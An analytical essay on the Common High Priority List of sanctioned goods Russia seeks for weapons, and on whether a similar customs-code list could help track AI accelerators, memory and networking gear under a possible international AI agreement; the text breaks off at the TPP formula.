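# The Common High Priority List as a model for a priority list of AI hardware

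## The Common High Priority List and the question it raises for AI

The Common High Priority List (CHPL) is a list of 50 customs codes for goods that Russia seeks for its weapons programmes. The United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan drew it up together, and each publishes its own copy. The codes cover microchips, radio equipment, ball bearings, lathes and many other goods that civilian buyers use every day. All four ban the export of these goods to Russia under sanctions that followed its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The list has a narrower purpose than the sanctions and is meant to help exporters, banks and customs officers look first at the goods Russian arms makers most need.

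Artificial intelligence poses a similar enforcement problem. Training and running the most capable AI systems takes large numbers of specialised chips. The United States restricts where those chips may go, but smugglers move them anyway. If states ever agreed to limit AI development, they would have to track the same chips, along with the memory and network equipment that make them useful. A shared priority list for that hardware, modelled on the CHPL, might help them do this, or it might add little to existing controls.

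### How export controls work, and how goods get round them

An export control is a law that stops a company from sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without its government's permission, usually a licence. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. A control may depend on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it or how the recipient will use it.

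The Russia sanctions work partly by naming recipients, many of them outside Russia. By September 2025, the US Commerce Department had barred exports to 790 organisations in Russia, 127 in China and Hong Kong, 41 in Türkiye and ten in India, according to *対ロシア制裁のリスクと対応の必要性* (2025), a briefing from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) on the risks that the sanctions create for exporters. The main reason to name companies outside Russia is diversion, the movement of a controlled item to a forbidden user or use, usually through a third country.

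The UK government's *Countering Russian sanctions evasion*, a guide for exporters last revised in February 2025, describes the usual chain. The Russian end user rarely approaches a Western manufacturer and instead works through a front company, which may be a registered business or just a name on the paperwork. The front company passes its request to an intermediary, typically a trading firm that probably also does honest business. The intermediary orders from the manufacturer or a distributor and names itself or another firm as the final customer. The goods leave the manufacturer's country with papers that look in order and arrive in a transit state, a country that diverted goods pass through, where someone sends them on to Russia. The UK government suggests extra checks on customers in 14 jurisdictions, including China, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, but says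 that listing a jurisdiction implies no blame.

Kyrgyzstan's trade statistics show the pattern of a transit state. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/506* (2026), Kyrgyz imports of CHPL goods from the EU in the first ten months of 2025 were almost 800 per cent higher than before the war, and Kyrgyz exports of these goods to Russia were 1,200 per cent higher. Growth rates of that size usually start from a small base, so they are better evidence of the direction of the trade than of its volume. Still, there is no obvious domestic reason for Kyrgyz industry to need so many more of these goods at this time, and the Council concluded that the Kyrgyz authorities had failed to stop the re-exports despite repeated requests.

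Diversion does not always require a criminal network. METI describes a Japanese manufacturer that shipped machine parts to a company in Thailand, which forwarded them to the manufacturer's Russian subsidiary at the manufacturer's request. METI noted that the manufacturer's sales staff and legal department had not communicated enough. In a cruder case, an Osaka trading company made 18 shipments of motorcycles, jet skis and similar goods to Russia in 2022 and 2023 and declared South Korea as their destination.

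Blacklisting companies is a weak defence against this, since a new front company costs little to register. The UK government therefore treats it as a warning sign if a customer was founded after 24 February 2022 and trades in military or dual-use goods. The main argument for organising the search by item is that the goods change more slowly than the buyers' names. A missile designed around a certain type of chip still needs that type, whoever places the order.

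### Two ways to name an item

Governments have to describe the goods they list so that an exporter, a bank clerk or a customs officer can match them against a shipment. They can choose between two systems.

The first is the Harmonized System (HS), the international nomenclature for traded goods that the World Customs Organization (WCO) maintains. Nearly every country uses it to set tariffs and compile trade statistics, so an HS code appears on practically every customs declaration. The code has six digits, which run from general to specific. In 8542.31, the 85 stands for electrical machinery, 8542 for electronic integrated circuits, and the last two digits for processors and controllers. Countries may add further digits. They also adopt new editions at different times, and a table from the WCO (2026) lists which of the 2012, 2017 and 2022 editions each member has confirmed using.

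The other system is used for export control itself. A US export control classification number (ECCN) describes an item by technical characteristics such as speed, precision or frequency range. ECCN 3A090, for example, covers chips above certain thresholds of computing performance and is the main entry under which the United States controls AI chips. Goods that are subject to US rules but match no entry on the control list get the label EAR99 and need no licence for most destinations.

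HS code 8542.31 covers both the controller in a washing machine and the processor in a supercomputer, so the code gives almost no information about what a chip can do. An ECCN distinguishes chips by capability, but it is a US classification that a bank in Dubai or a customs officer in Bishkek may never see. The four governments built the CHPL on HS codes and accepted their breadth. In the US version, BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), the 50 codes include items under 27 different ECCNs, including 3A090, as well as unlisted EAR99 goods.

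### The fifty codes

According to the European Commission's *List of Common High Priority Items* (2024), the four partners chose items that had been found in Russian military systems on the battlefield, and items critical to developing, making or using those systems. The Commission names the Kalibr and Kh-101 cruise missiles, the Orlan-10 drone and the Ka-52 attack helicopter among these systems. Investigators who take captured weapons apart supply much of the evidence for the first criterion. The second criterion allows the list to include lathes, which are used to make weapons but are not found in them, as well as microchips.

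The codes fall into four tiers, two of which have an A and a B part.

| Tier | Codes | Kind of goods | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Integrated circuits | Processors and controllers (8542.31), memories (8542.32) |
| 2 | 5 | Communications, radio navigation and passive electronic parts | Switching and routing apparatus (8517.62), tantalum capacitors (8532.21) |
| 3.A | 16 | Further electronic components | Digital cameras (8525.89), diodes (8541.10) |
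| 3.B | 9 | Mechanical, optical and other components | Ball bearings (8482.10), parts of aircraft and drones (8807.30) |
| 4.A | 11 | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Chipmaking machines (8486.20), oscilloscopes (9030.20) |
| 4.B | 5 | Computer-controlled machine tools and their parts | Machining centres (8457.10), horizontal lathes (8458.11) |

BIS gives reasons for the order of the upper tiers. Tier 1 items are of the highest concern because they are critical to precision-guided weapons, Russia does not make them and few manufacturers anywhere do. Russia may have some domestic production of Tier 2 goods but prefers to buy them from the United States and its allies. Tier 3.A goods have a broader range of suppliers, so they are harder to keep from Russia. The lower tiers describe types of goods more than degrees of urgency, and BIS gives no reason in its definitions for ranking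 machining centres below ball bearings.

The CHPL directs attention to 50 of the more than 5,000 six-digit codes in the Harmonized System, or about one in a hundred. The list itself does not ban any exports. Each government does that through its own sanctions law, which covers many more goods. Japan, for instance, also forbids exports of lorries, jewellery and alcoholic drinks to Russia. The UK government's *Russia Sanctions* notice states that every listed item is already under UK sanctions and that the list does not show their full extent. A company can therefore legally ship a listed capacitor to an honest buyer in Germany, but it would break the law by shipping a banned bulldozer to Russia, even though bulldozers are not on the list. Some legal duties now refer to the listed codes, especially in the EU, but separate legislation created those duties.

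### From nine codes to fifty

The list grew quickly and then stopped growing. On 19 May 2023, BIS and the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, asked exporters and banks to be vigilant about nine HS codes, which now make up Tiers 1 and 2. The UK published its own list on 30 May, according to the government's change log. That first version had 38 items in four tiers, and BIS published 38 codes in July. At that stage, the European Commission's *Addressing the circumvention of EU export restrictions against Russia* called the 38 codes "High Priority Battlefield Items".

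Officials from the four partners met in Washington in September 2023 and added seven codes, which brought the total to 45. BIS's *Commerce, International Partners Continue Coordination in Response to Russia's Illegal Invasion* (2023) mentions bearings for heavy vehicles and antennae for navigation systems. A comparison of the list's versions shows that four of the new codes are for bearings, one is for antennae, one is for other parts of radio and television equipment, and one is for optical measuring instruments. The partners also split Tier 3 into electronic and mechanical sections at this point. Japan published the 45 codes the following month in METI's *ロシア向け輸出禁止措置と「Common High Priority Items」等の輸出における注意について* (2023), a notice to exporters.

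In February 2024 the partners added five codes for computer-controlled machine tools and their parts, as Tier 4.B, bringing the list to 50 codes. The new codes differ in kind from most of the earlier ones, which cover equipment for making electronics or parts that end up in weapons. A machining centre can cut metal parts to high precision for years, so a single diverted machine matters for longer than a single diverted chip.

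None of the four governments appears to have changed its codes since then. The American and European versions still date from February 2024. The UK government's log records only translations after the machine tools were added, the last of them in August 2024, into Russian, Turkish, Armenian, Georgian, Kazakh, Uzbek and Mandarin. These languages suggest where the government thinks the goods go. METI's briefing of September 2025 has the same 50 codes in the same tiers. In October 2026 the KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics, was still sorting Russia's imports by those tiers in *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026).

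The list has gone nearly three years without an amendment, which is odd given that the UK government calls it "living" and the Commission calls it "not static". One possible explanation is that the codes are broad enough to cover new parts already. For example, a newly discovered microcontroller still falls under 8542.31. Another is that the partners have put less effort into coordination. The published record does not show which explanation is correct.

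### The hardware in question

An AI counterpart to the CHPL would have to cover three kinds of goods: accelerators, high-bandwidth memory and networking gear.

An accelerator is a chip built for the calculations that AI training and use require. Most of those calculations multiply large tables of numbers, work that splits easily into small sums a chip can do all at once. An ordinary processor has perhaps a few dozen powerful cores, while an accelerator has thousands of simple ones. The best-known accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and its rivals first developed for video games and now also build for data centres. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, became the usual benchmark for comparing accelerators. The Congressional Research Service, in *U.S. Export Controls and China*, puts GPUs in the same class of advanced chips as field-programmable gate arrays, which customers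 can reconfigure after manufacture, and application-specific integrated circuits, which designers tailor to one job. Google's AI chips are application-specific. An accelerator may cross a border as a bare chip, on a circuit board or inside a server with seven others, and can look quite different to a customs officer in each form.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of memory chips stacked on top of one another and connected vertically. It sits beside the accelerator in the same package and feeds it data. Accelerators can calculate faster than conventional memory can supply them with data, so without HBM they would spend time idle. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States have made nearly all of the world's supply. Customs officers could in principle pick out the stacks while they are separate goods, but enforcement is harder after packaging, when the stacks are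 part of the accelerator and no declaration lists them.

Networking gear consists of the switches, adapters and optical links that join many accelerators into one cluster. No single chip can train a leading AI model in a reasonable time, so developers spread the work over thousands of chips, which have to exchange intermediate results continually during training. A slow network leaves the accelerators idle. Networking gear is the least specific to AI of the three kinds of hardware, because ordinary data centres and telephone companies also buy switches and optical links, often from the same suppliers.

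All three already fall at least partly inside the CHPL. Processors and memories are Tier 1 codes, and switching and routing apparatus is a Tier 2 code, 8517.62. In April 2026 the Council of the European Union singled out 8517.62 and one other code for Kyrgyzstan, citing field communications and drone telemetry. The overlap exists mostly because the codes are broad, since Russia's missile makers have little use for data-centre switches. It would not help an inspector find AI hardware in particular, because anyone searching 8542.31 for accelerators would have to separate them from all the other processors traded under that code.

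### What an AI agreement might limit

Here, an AI agreement means an agreement between states that limits or sets conditions on AI development or the hardware it needs. It might cap the computation used to train a single model, or require owners to declare large clusters and admit inspectors. It might also restrict the manufacture of new accelerators, or allow their sale only to countries that accept the same terms. No agreement limiting AI hardware is in force as of December 2026.

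Existing export controls are national, chiefly those of the United States. The most recent American measure, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), appeared in November and requires a licence for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for US-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS chose these countries because they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which applies to AI the language used for transit states in the Russia sanctions.

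*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, is the most detailed draft of what an agreement could contain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published it in November 2025. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a level that leading developers passed some years ago. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and the parties would track accelerators so that none went missing. Scher and his colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

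Diversion would matter so much because the threshold of 16 corresponds to two standard servers, which fit in a van. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. The figure is an extrapolation from known cases and could be far off in either direction. But if the median is right, and those chips were roughly comparable to H100s, one year's smuggling would fill more than 8,000 clusters of the size at which the draft's monitoring begins. An agreement of this kind would depend on catching hardware before it disappeared, and customs officers, freight companies and banks in many countries would have to help.

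Nobody seems to have published a proposal for an AI counterpart to the CHPL. This may be an oversight, or the two cases may really differ. The CHPL is useful because the bans on trade with Russia are so wide that no one can check everything with equal care. AI chip controls start from a few technical thresholds and a small number of products, so a priority list would have less to select from. The case for an AI hardware list would have to rest mainly on the CHPL's other benefit, a common reference that people outside the United States can use without knowing American control numbers.

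## Finding out which items belong on the list

A common list helps only if it names the right goods. The governments behind the CHPL had an unusual advantage in choosing them, because Russia fired its weapons into Ukraine, where specialists could take the remains apart. Getting from those remains to a customs code takes several steps, most of which involve some judgement.

### From wreckage to a customs code

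Soldiers and security services recover the remains of weapons after a strike or an interception, and Ukrainian laboratories examine them. Ukraine's anti-corruption agency, NACP, has thanked the State Research Institute of Forensic Expertise and other research centres for identifying the parts. Outside investigators also get access, including Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation that documents weapons in war zones. CAR photographs each item and records the place, date and markings. It does not base investigations on pictures from social media because, according to its *Component commonalities in advanced Russian weapon systems* (2022), their origin is hard to verify and they often don't show the markings.

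A missile's electronics sit in separate units, such as a navigation receiver or a flight computer, and each unit holds circuit boards with many small parts. Specialists open the units and read the markings on each part. A chip typically carries a logo, a part number and a code for its production date, which is sometimes precise to the week. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), which draws on CAR's fieldwork, describes a voltage converter from a Shahed drone that came down in Ukraine. The wreck was found in April 2023, and the converter's markings showed that it was made in the week of 9 to 15 January that year.

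A logo identifies a part's brand but not necessarily where it was made, because many chip companies only design their products and pay a factory in another country to make them. Some logos are also fake, as brand owners have confirmed to CAR. *Enabling War Crimes* (2023), a report on the companies whose parts turn up in Russian weapons, accepted the risk of fakes and treated the parts as genuine, partly because leaked Russian "shopping lists" showed an intention to buy from the same manufacturers. CAR instead asks the manufacturer. Between February 2022 and April 2025, it sent more than 1,500 trace requests about parts from Russian, Iranian and North Korean missiles and drones.

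The next task is to find each part's customs code. War & Sanctions' *Kh-101 Missile*, a page in the database of Ukraine's defence intelligence service, covers a cruise missile that Russian bombers launch. It breaks the missile down into units, such as the SN-99 satellite navigation system, and lists 138 parts. The first is a DC/DC converter, which changes one direct-current voltage into another so that components with different needs can share a power supply. It fits most naturally under Harmonized System code 8504.40, static convertors, which is in Tier 3.A. A single chip that did the same job would probably fall under 8542.39, a Tier 1 code for integrated circuits. Two parts with the same function can therefore be in different tiers because of how they are built.

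The step also throws away most of what the laboratory learned, since 8504.40 covers phone chargers and laptop power supplies as well.

Governments then decide which codes to list. BIS links the nine codes in Tiers 1 and 2 to parts found in Russian missiles and drones, but its notice sets no minimum number of finds and does not explain how the partners weighed a part's military value against the volume of legitimate trade. In *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement*, Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues (2024) used the official list, which then had 45 six-digit codes, alongside their own list of 485 ten-digit codes. They left out some official items with mainly civilian uses, such as smartphones, and added goods they thought the governments had missed. The two totals are not directly comparable because a ten-digit code covers a much narrower range of goods.

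### Three collections of parts

Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, published the first large survey, *Silicon Lifeline* (Byrne, Somerville and colleagues), in August 2022. It examined 27 Russian systems, including cruise missiles, radios and electronic warfare equipment, and found at least 450 types of foreign-made component, of which 317 appeared to come from American companies (Euromaidan Press, *Some 450 foreign-made microelectronic components identified in Russian weapons recovered in Ukraine*, 2022). One 9M727 cruise missile contained 31 foreign parts (MacAskill, Reuters, 2022).

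CAR's collection is larger and still growing. By September 2022 it had identified more than 650 component models from 144 non-Russian manufacturers. By 2025, Hayes reports, its teams had documented well over 12,000 components in weapons from Russia, Iran and North Korea, with about 300 manufacturers in the sample. That total is not directly comparable with RUSI's count of distinct types, because it can include many copies of the same part.

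The Ukrainian database is the easiest for an outsider to use. NACP opened it in December 2023 with more than 2,000 components (NACP 2023), and the defence intelligence service now runs it. By June 2025 War & Sanctions listed 4,876 components from 170 weapons, and on 13 November 2026 its *Foreign components in weapons* listed 6,377 from 214.

Ukraine has an interest in publicising Western parts in Russian missiles, so its figures are worth comparing with CAR's. Bilousova and colleagues counted 2,797 parts in the Ukrainian database around the start of 2024 and attributed 72 per cent to American companies. In CAR's data, only a third of the components in Russian missiles and drones carry American brands. Much of the difference arises because the Ukrainian database listed only foreign parts, while CAR also counts Russian parts and those it cannot identify. Among foreign parts alone, CAR's American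 share would be well over a third. More importantly, both sources show that Russian weapons contain large numbers of parts from countries that ban their sale to Russia.

### What the wreckage revealed

Most of these parts are ordinary. Before the war, according to Hayes, export control officials treated small commercial electronics such as antennas and motion sensors as low-risk, but CAR found that they were central components of precision weapons. Manufacturers and governments often answered CAR's trace requests by saying that the part had needed no export licence when it was sold. An EU company whose signal relay was found in a North Korean missile explained that it mass-produced the relays without serial numbers, sold them through several distributors and could not see who bought them after that.

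The finding also produced the myth that Russian forces were stripping dishwashers and refrigerators for parts. Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, made this claim at a Senate hearing in May 2022, but CAR has found no direct evidence for it. The likelier explanation is that missile builders and appliance makers use some of the same components, and both can buy them from distributors.

The reuse of parts across weapons was just as useful to the people drawing up the list. In 2022 Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found identical boards, with the same foreign components, in the on-board computers of the Kh-101 missile and the Ka-52 attack helicopter. If every weapon had used different parts, 50 codes could not have covered much. CAR later checked the list against the components of the Russian Kh-69 cruise missile, a North Korean ballistic missile and the Shahed family of drones, and found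 that less than ten per cent of those components fell outside it.

That result is encouraging, but a good fit was likely because the partners had built the list from finds of the same kind. Several codes are also catch-all categories. For example, 8548.00 covers electrical parts that have no other place in their chapter of the tariff, and 8541.59 covers semiconductor devices "not elsewhere specified". A list with such codes will rarely miss an electronic part. CAR's test measured how many weapon parts the codes cover, but not how much harmless trade they also cover, which determines how much work the list creates for a bank or a customs office.

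### Where the evidence runs out

Investigators see only part of what falls on Ukraine, often in poor condition. They learn little about weapons that Russia seldom fires, such as the Oreshnik, a new intermediate-range missile. *What is Oreshnik Made Of?*, by the Ukrainian anti-corruption organisation NAKO, analysed debris from two strikes, in November 2024 and January 2026, and found mostly Russian and Belarusian chips of low or medium complexity. NAKO stresses that the analysis covers only the components that experts recovered and identified. Even so, a list based mainly on drones and older cruise missiles could be a poor guide to what the Oreshnik's makers need.

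The dates on parts can also be misleading. In one Kh-69 that fell near Kyiv in August 2024, 29 per cent of the parts from 2021 were Russian, against 90 per cent of those from 2023. Russian factories may have replaced foreign suppliers, but one missile is not enough to show this. Foreign parts probably spend longer in warehouses and with middlemen before they reach a missile, so the newest parts in any Russian weapon will tend to be Russian anyway.

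Wreckage is least informative about the route a component took. CAR traced two components from North Korean missiles to a European manufacturer, which had legally exported them to a distributor in Hong Kong. The distributor's records listed three Chinese wholesalers as customers, but CAR could trace the components no further. Chip companies face the same difficulty. A witness at a US Senate hearing said that tracing raises questions of customer confidentiality and that parts pass through many hands as buyers resell them (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). According to Army Technology, AMD's chief compliance officer told senators that the parts are often old, "sometimes decades old", in which case the sale may have been legal. Still, CAR traced hundreds of separate supply chains back to a handful of large distributors, which are easier to supervise than thousands of small traders.

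The machine tools in Tier 4.B stay in the factory, and CAR's breakdown of the three weapons includes none, so evidence about them must come from other sources. According to DroneXL (2026), Ukraine's defence intelligence service also keeps a catalogue of 1,454 pieces of foreign equipment in 181 Russian weapons factories. In October 2026 it published the supply chain of Kometa, a module that protects missiles and drones against jamming. Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026) reported that the service named 13 pieces of foreign production equipment as well as 37 foreign components.

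Trade records can show how much Russia buys and from whom, which wreckage cannot. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Chinese Export of Restricted High Priority Battlefield Items to Russia* examined more than 295,000 records of Tier 1 goods that Chinese companies sent to Russian importers between May 2022 and December 2023. But a search like this starts from the listed codes, so it will not find an important part that is missing from the list.

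The CHPL thus already depends on sources other than battlefield finds, and Russia can close those off more easily. In November 2026 Russia's security service, the FSB, classified information on foreign components in Russian weapons, according to Militarnyi's *FSB Russia Classifies Data on Foreign Components in Russian Weapons* (2026). That could stop leaks from factories and purchasing departments, but it will not stop Ukrainians from taking apart the missiles they recover.

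### Choosing AI hardware without wreckage

Investigators cannot take apart AI clusters as they do recovered weapons, because the clusters stay in buildings that their owners control. A few AI chips do turn up in weapons. In August 2026, CZ Defence's *Sanctions Aren't Working?* (2026) described an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for robots and drones, in a Russian S-71 missile. Nvidia has called the modules "consumer-grade products sold to students, developers, and startups". The Jetson can run a trained model on board a missile, but it is far too weak to be a sensible choice for training a leading one. A list based on such finds would therefore direct inspectors to hobbyists' electronics rather than to the chips used to train leading models.

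Engineering knowledge is a better place to start. Nvidia publishes enough about its H100 accelerator for anyone to work out which parts a cluster needs, without intelligence work or laboratory analysis. A standard server holds eight H100s, each with five working stacks of HBM, and usually has one network adapter per accelerator. A cluster of 10,000 accelerators therefore needs 1,250 servers, 50,000 HBM stacks and about 10,000 adapters, plus the switches and optical links between them.

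Other evidence would have to show how the hardware moves. The main sources compare as follows.

| Source | Russian weapons | AI hardware | Main weakness for AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered equipment | Thousands of parts from missiles and drones | Little beyond small modules in weapons | Clusters stay in guarded buildings |
| Engineering knowledge | General needs of a guided weapon, few details of Russian designs | Published specifications of chips, servers and networks | Reveals what a builder needs but not how the builder gets it |
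| Seizures | Parts that officers stop on the way to Russia | Models, packaging and false descriptions | Depend on where officers look |
| Court records | Brokers, payments and routes | The same, often with exact product names | Appear long after the shipment |
| Customs data | Volumes, sellers and importers | The same | Mix accelerators with ordinary electronics |
| Company records | Sales to distributors, often without serial numbers | Serial numbers, sales, repairs and data-centre customers | Companies may have commercial reasons not to look or share |

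The last row may be the most promising. A data-centre accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars and has its own serial number, so its maker can at least identify the first buyer. The relay manufacturer could not do that for a part it sold by the thousand. An inspector who found an accelerator in the wrong country would have a much better chance of tracing it than CAR has of tracing a voltage converter.

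### Are the critical parts known in advance?

An AI hardware list might not need anything like CAR's fieldwork. Russia keeps its missile designs secret, and the missiles contain interchangeable parts from hundreds of manufacturers, whereas AI hardware comes from a few companies that advertise what it can do. Engineers could name accelerators, HBM and networking gear as the critical goods without seeing any smuggled chips. The machine tools on the CHPL are a precedent, since the partners listed them for their use in making weapons.

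The broad categories of hardware that AI needs are already known, just as engineers knew before 2022 that a cruise missile needs a navigation receiver, a processor and a power supply. But export controls did not adequately account for Russia's ability to get these as commercial parts from ordinary distributors. Many of the parts needed no licence. An AI list could repeat the mistake if the people drafting it assumed that accelerators are always shipped on their own in the manufacturer's box. Accelerators may also be shipped inside a reseller's server, or as gaming cards with enough computing power to be useful. HBM could be exported attached to a cheap chip and removed at its destination.

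In October 2024 the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart an accelerator from Huawei, the Chinese technology company, and found that TSMC of Taiwan had made the processor inside. US rules had long barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. Huawei's demand for advanced chips was already well known, so a list of critical parts would have added nothing. The teardown was useful because it showed that an order had got past the controls at the factory, before there was a finished accelerator to smuggle.

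The American rule of November 2026 on advanced chips also treats leakage as several different problems. Besides requiring licences for countries with a high risk of diversion, BIS tightened the conditions under which chip factories and packaging companies may supply designers in restricted destinations. It also restricted exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and other countries of concern. Rented chips can stay at the location given in their paperwork, so seizures and customs data would show nothing unusual. Only the data centre's customer records could reveal who was using the hardware. An item list would not solve this problem, even if the evidence behind it were good.

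When a list is based on seizures, later seizures will seem to confirm it, because officers search for the listed goods and so seize mainly those. The CHPL's battlefield evidence largely avoids this problem because Russia chose the parts in its missiles without regard to where Western customs officers were looking, so the wreckage could contain parts that nobody expected. Governments could get some independent evidence by opening a random sample of shipments outside the listed categories, or by checking the serial numbers in a random sample of data centres. They would need such checks to learn what the list was missing, but the checks would be hard to defend in a budget because they would cost money and mostly find nothing.

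A photograph of a branded chip recovered from missile wreckage also gives the chip's manufacturer and a transit state a reason to act, even if neither cares much about the sanctions. An AI list would rest instead on engineers' judgements about what a cluster requires, and a government that lost trade because of the list could dispute those judgements. States that had already agreed on a limit for cluster size would have less room to argue, because the limit would fairly directly determine which parts are critical.

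The more narrowly the list described goods, the more evidence of leakage it would need. The CHPL's broad codes have needed almost no amendment since the start of 2024, although the Ukrainian database has more than doubled. A list of particular chips, boards and servers would give inspectors far more precise instructions, but it would go out of date as soon as smugglers switched to a product it did not name.

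## Describing the items: customs codes, technical thresholds and part numbers

The HS codes in the CHPL are too broad to distinguish powerful chips from other chips, and the technical thresholds in ECCNs only help people who know a chip's specifications. A manufacturer's part number identifies a specific product. An AI hardware list would probably have to combine all three. The customs codes come first because they determine which shipments people examine.

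### The customs codes for AI hardware

An accelerator's customs code changes on the way from the factory to the data centre. A bare chip falls under 8542.31, like any other processor. Once a manufacturer mounts it on a board that plugs into a computer, it usually falls under 8473.30 as a computer part. A server with eight accelerators falls under 8471.50 as a processing unit.

Importers can ask a customs authority to classify a product before they ship it, and American rulings broadly confirm this pattern. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) classified a server under 8471.50 in *The tariff classification of a data processing server from Poland* (2026). It gave the same code to a board with its own combined CPU and graphics chip in *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China*. In *The tariff classification of an External Graphics Processing Unit from Taiwan* (2025), CBP put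 an external graphics unit under 8473.30 because it works only when connected to a computer.

A recent court case shows that customs codes still leave room for argument. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States* (Wang 2026), the US Court of International Trade had to classify the CMP 170HX, an Nvidia board for mining cryptocurrency whose processor has the same basic design as Nvidia's A100 accelerator. To count as a computer part, the board had to be a part or accessory of a general-purpose computer and be used mainly with such computers. The court found that the board was a part because it could not calculate anything without a host processor. The importer's servers ran only mining software, but the court still considered them general-purpose computers because the owner could have installed another operating system. The court therefore classified the board under 8473.30.

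The government had argued for 8543.90, a residual code for parts of electrical machines, even though its customs service had accepted 8473.30 when the goods arrived. The importer brought in the boards in autumn 2021, and the ruling came in January 2026. An AI accelerator board would probably pass the same tests, since it also needs a host processor. But governments can disagree about which code applies, as this one did with its own customs service, so a shared list would be safer if it named every plausible code.

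Sellers can also change a code by shipping a machine in pieces. CBP's *The tariff classification of the Reconfigurable Dataflow Unit from China* (2022) dealt with a rack-mounted chassis for speeding up AI work, imported without its processors, memory and interface cards. CBP thought the working machine would fall under heading 8471 as a unit of a data-processing system. It classified the empty chassis under 8473.30 because the chassis could not operate.

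The remaining code, 8471.80, covers other units of data-processing machines. Its boundary with 8473.30 has been uncertain for decades. In January 1996 U.S. Customs and Border Protection (1996) classified a graphics accelerator board as a computer part, and in August *The tariff classification of a graphics accelerator, software, and interface cards* (1996) put another graphics accelerator under 8471.80. The products may have differed in ways that justified the different classifications.

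Memory and networking gear are simpler to classify. HBM stacks fall under 8542.32, the code for memories, as long as they remain separate goods. Switches and network adapters fall under 8517.62.

| Hardware | HS code | Other goods with the same code | CHPL tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare accelerator chip | 8542.31 | Microcontrollers, phone and laptop processors | 1 |
| HBM stack | 8542.32 | Memory chips for phones and cars | 1 |
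| Switch or network adapter | 8517.62 | Home and office routers | 2 |
| Server with accelerators | 8471.50 | Ordinary servers | 3.A |
| Other data-processing unit | 8471.80 | Various computer add-ons | 4.A |
| Accelerator board | 8473.30 | Motherboards without processors, memory modules | Not listed |

All of these codes except 8473.30 are already on the CHPL. BIS also lists 3A090, the control number for advanced AI chips, among the control numbers that the CHPL's codes include, and the law firm Thompson Hine recorded it in the September 2023 version. The CHPL has therefore formally covered AI chips since at least then. It does not name 4A090, the related entry for computers and boards that contain such chips, but a server of that kind would fall under a listed code.

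The missing code matters more for AI hardware than for missiles. Weapons makers mostly need loose components, which they solder onto boards of their own design, while buyers of AI hardware want finished boards and servers. A list that copied the CHPL's codes would therefore leave out one of the main forms in which accelerators are shipped.

Adding 8473.30 would fix that omission, but the codes would still be too broad. The same six-digit code covers a microcontroller that costs less than a dollar and an accelerator that costs tens of thousands. Customs declarations usually also give value and quantity, so an officer could pick out shipments with a high price per item. That would help catch careless smugglers, but others would understate the value.

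### Longer codes and the next revision

The United States now separates some of these goods with extra digits. According to International Trade Today's *ITC Issues Semiannual Revision to 2024 HTS* (2024), all processors and controllers shared one ten-digit code until July 2024; the new codes distinguish controllers by bit length and give GPUs (8542.31.0040), central processors and reconfigurable chips a code each.

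This solves the microcontroller problem, but only for bare chips entering or leaving the United States. The GPU code still covers both laptop graphics chips and data-centre accelerators. Google's AI chips are not GPUs and would presumably fall under "other" processors. The extra digits also don't apply abroad. A customs officer in Malaysia uses Malaysia's codes, which share only their first six digits with the American ones.

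National codes are at least easy to change. The U.S. International Trade Commission's *484(f) Committee* explains that a committee of officials from the commission, the customs service and the Census Bureau is responsible for the American ones. These ten-digit codes are for statistics and have no legal force. The commission's *484(f) Committee Changes to the HTS and Schedule B* records that in July 2026 the committee created separate codes for organic Brussels sprouts and hydrogen-powered fork-lift trucks, but changed nothing under headings 8471 or 8473. It could presumably create a code for data-centre accelerator boards too. Members of an AI agreement could each do the same and publish a table matching their codes.

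A new six-digit code would be better, because almost every country would use it. Growth in trade can be enough to justify one, as it was for electric toothbrushes (8509.50), according to the World Customs Organization's *Correlation Tables HS 2022*. But a new code would take much longer. The next edition of the Harmonized System takes effect on 1 January 2028, after a six-year review. It adds 428 subheadings, according to the World Customs Organization's *Amendments effective from 1 January 2028*, whose summary focuses on vaccines, dietary supplements and plastic waste and mentions no code for AI chips. Reviews normally take five years, so a code for accelerators that missed the 2028 edition would probably not take effect until about 2033.

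The 2028 edition does set a useful precedent by splitting plastic waste into hazardous waste, waste that needs the importing country's consent, and other waste, to match the categories of the Basel Convention, the treaty on trade in hazardous waste. Parties to an AI agreement could likewise ask for codes that match their own categories. Some six-digit codes also already include a technical limit. For example, code 8541.21 on the CHPL covers only transistors that dissipate less than one watt. A subheading for processors above a certain computing power would follow the same principle, although computing power is harder to measure than wattage.

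### Total processing performance

The US measure of a chip's computing power is total processing performance (TPP). The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), a presidential proclamation that imposed a tariff on certain AI chips, sets out the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

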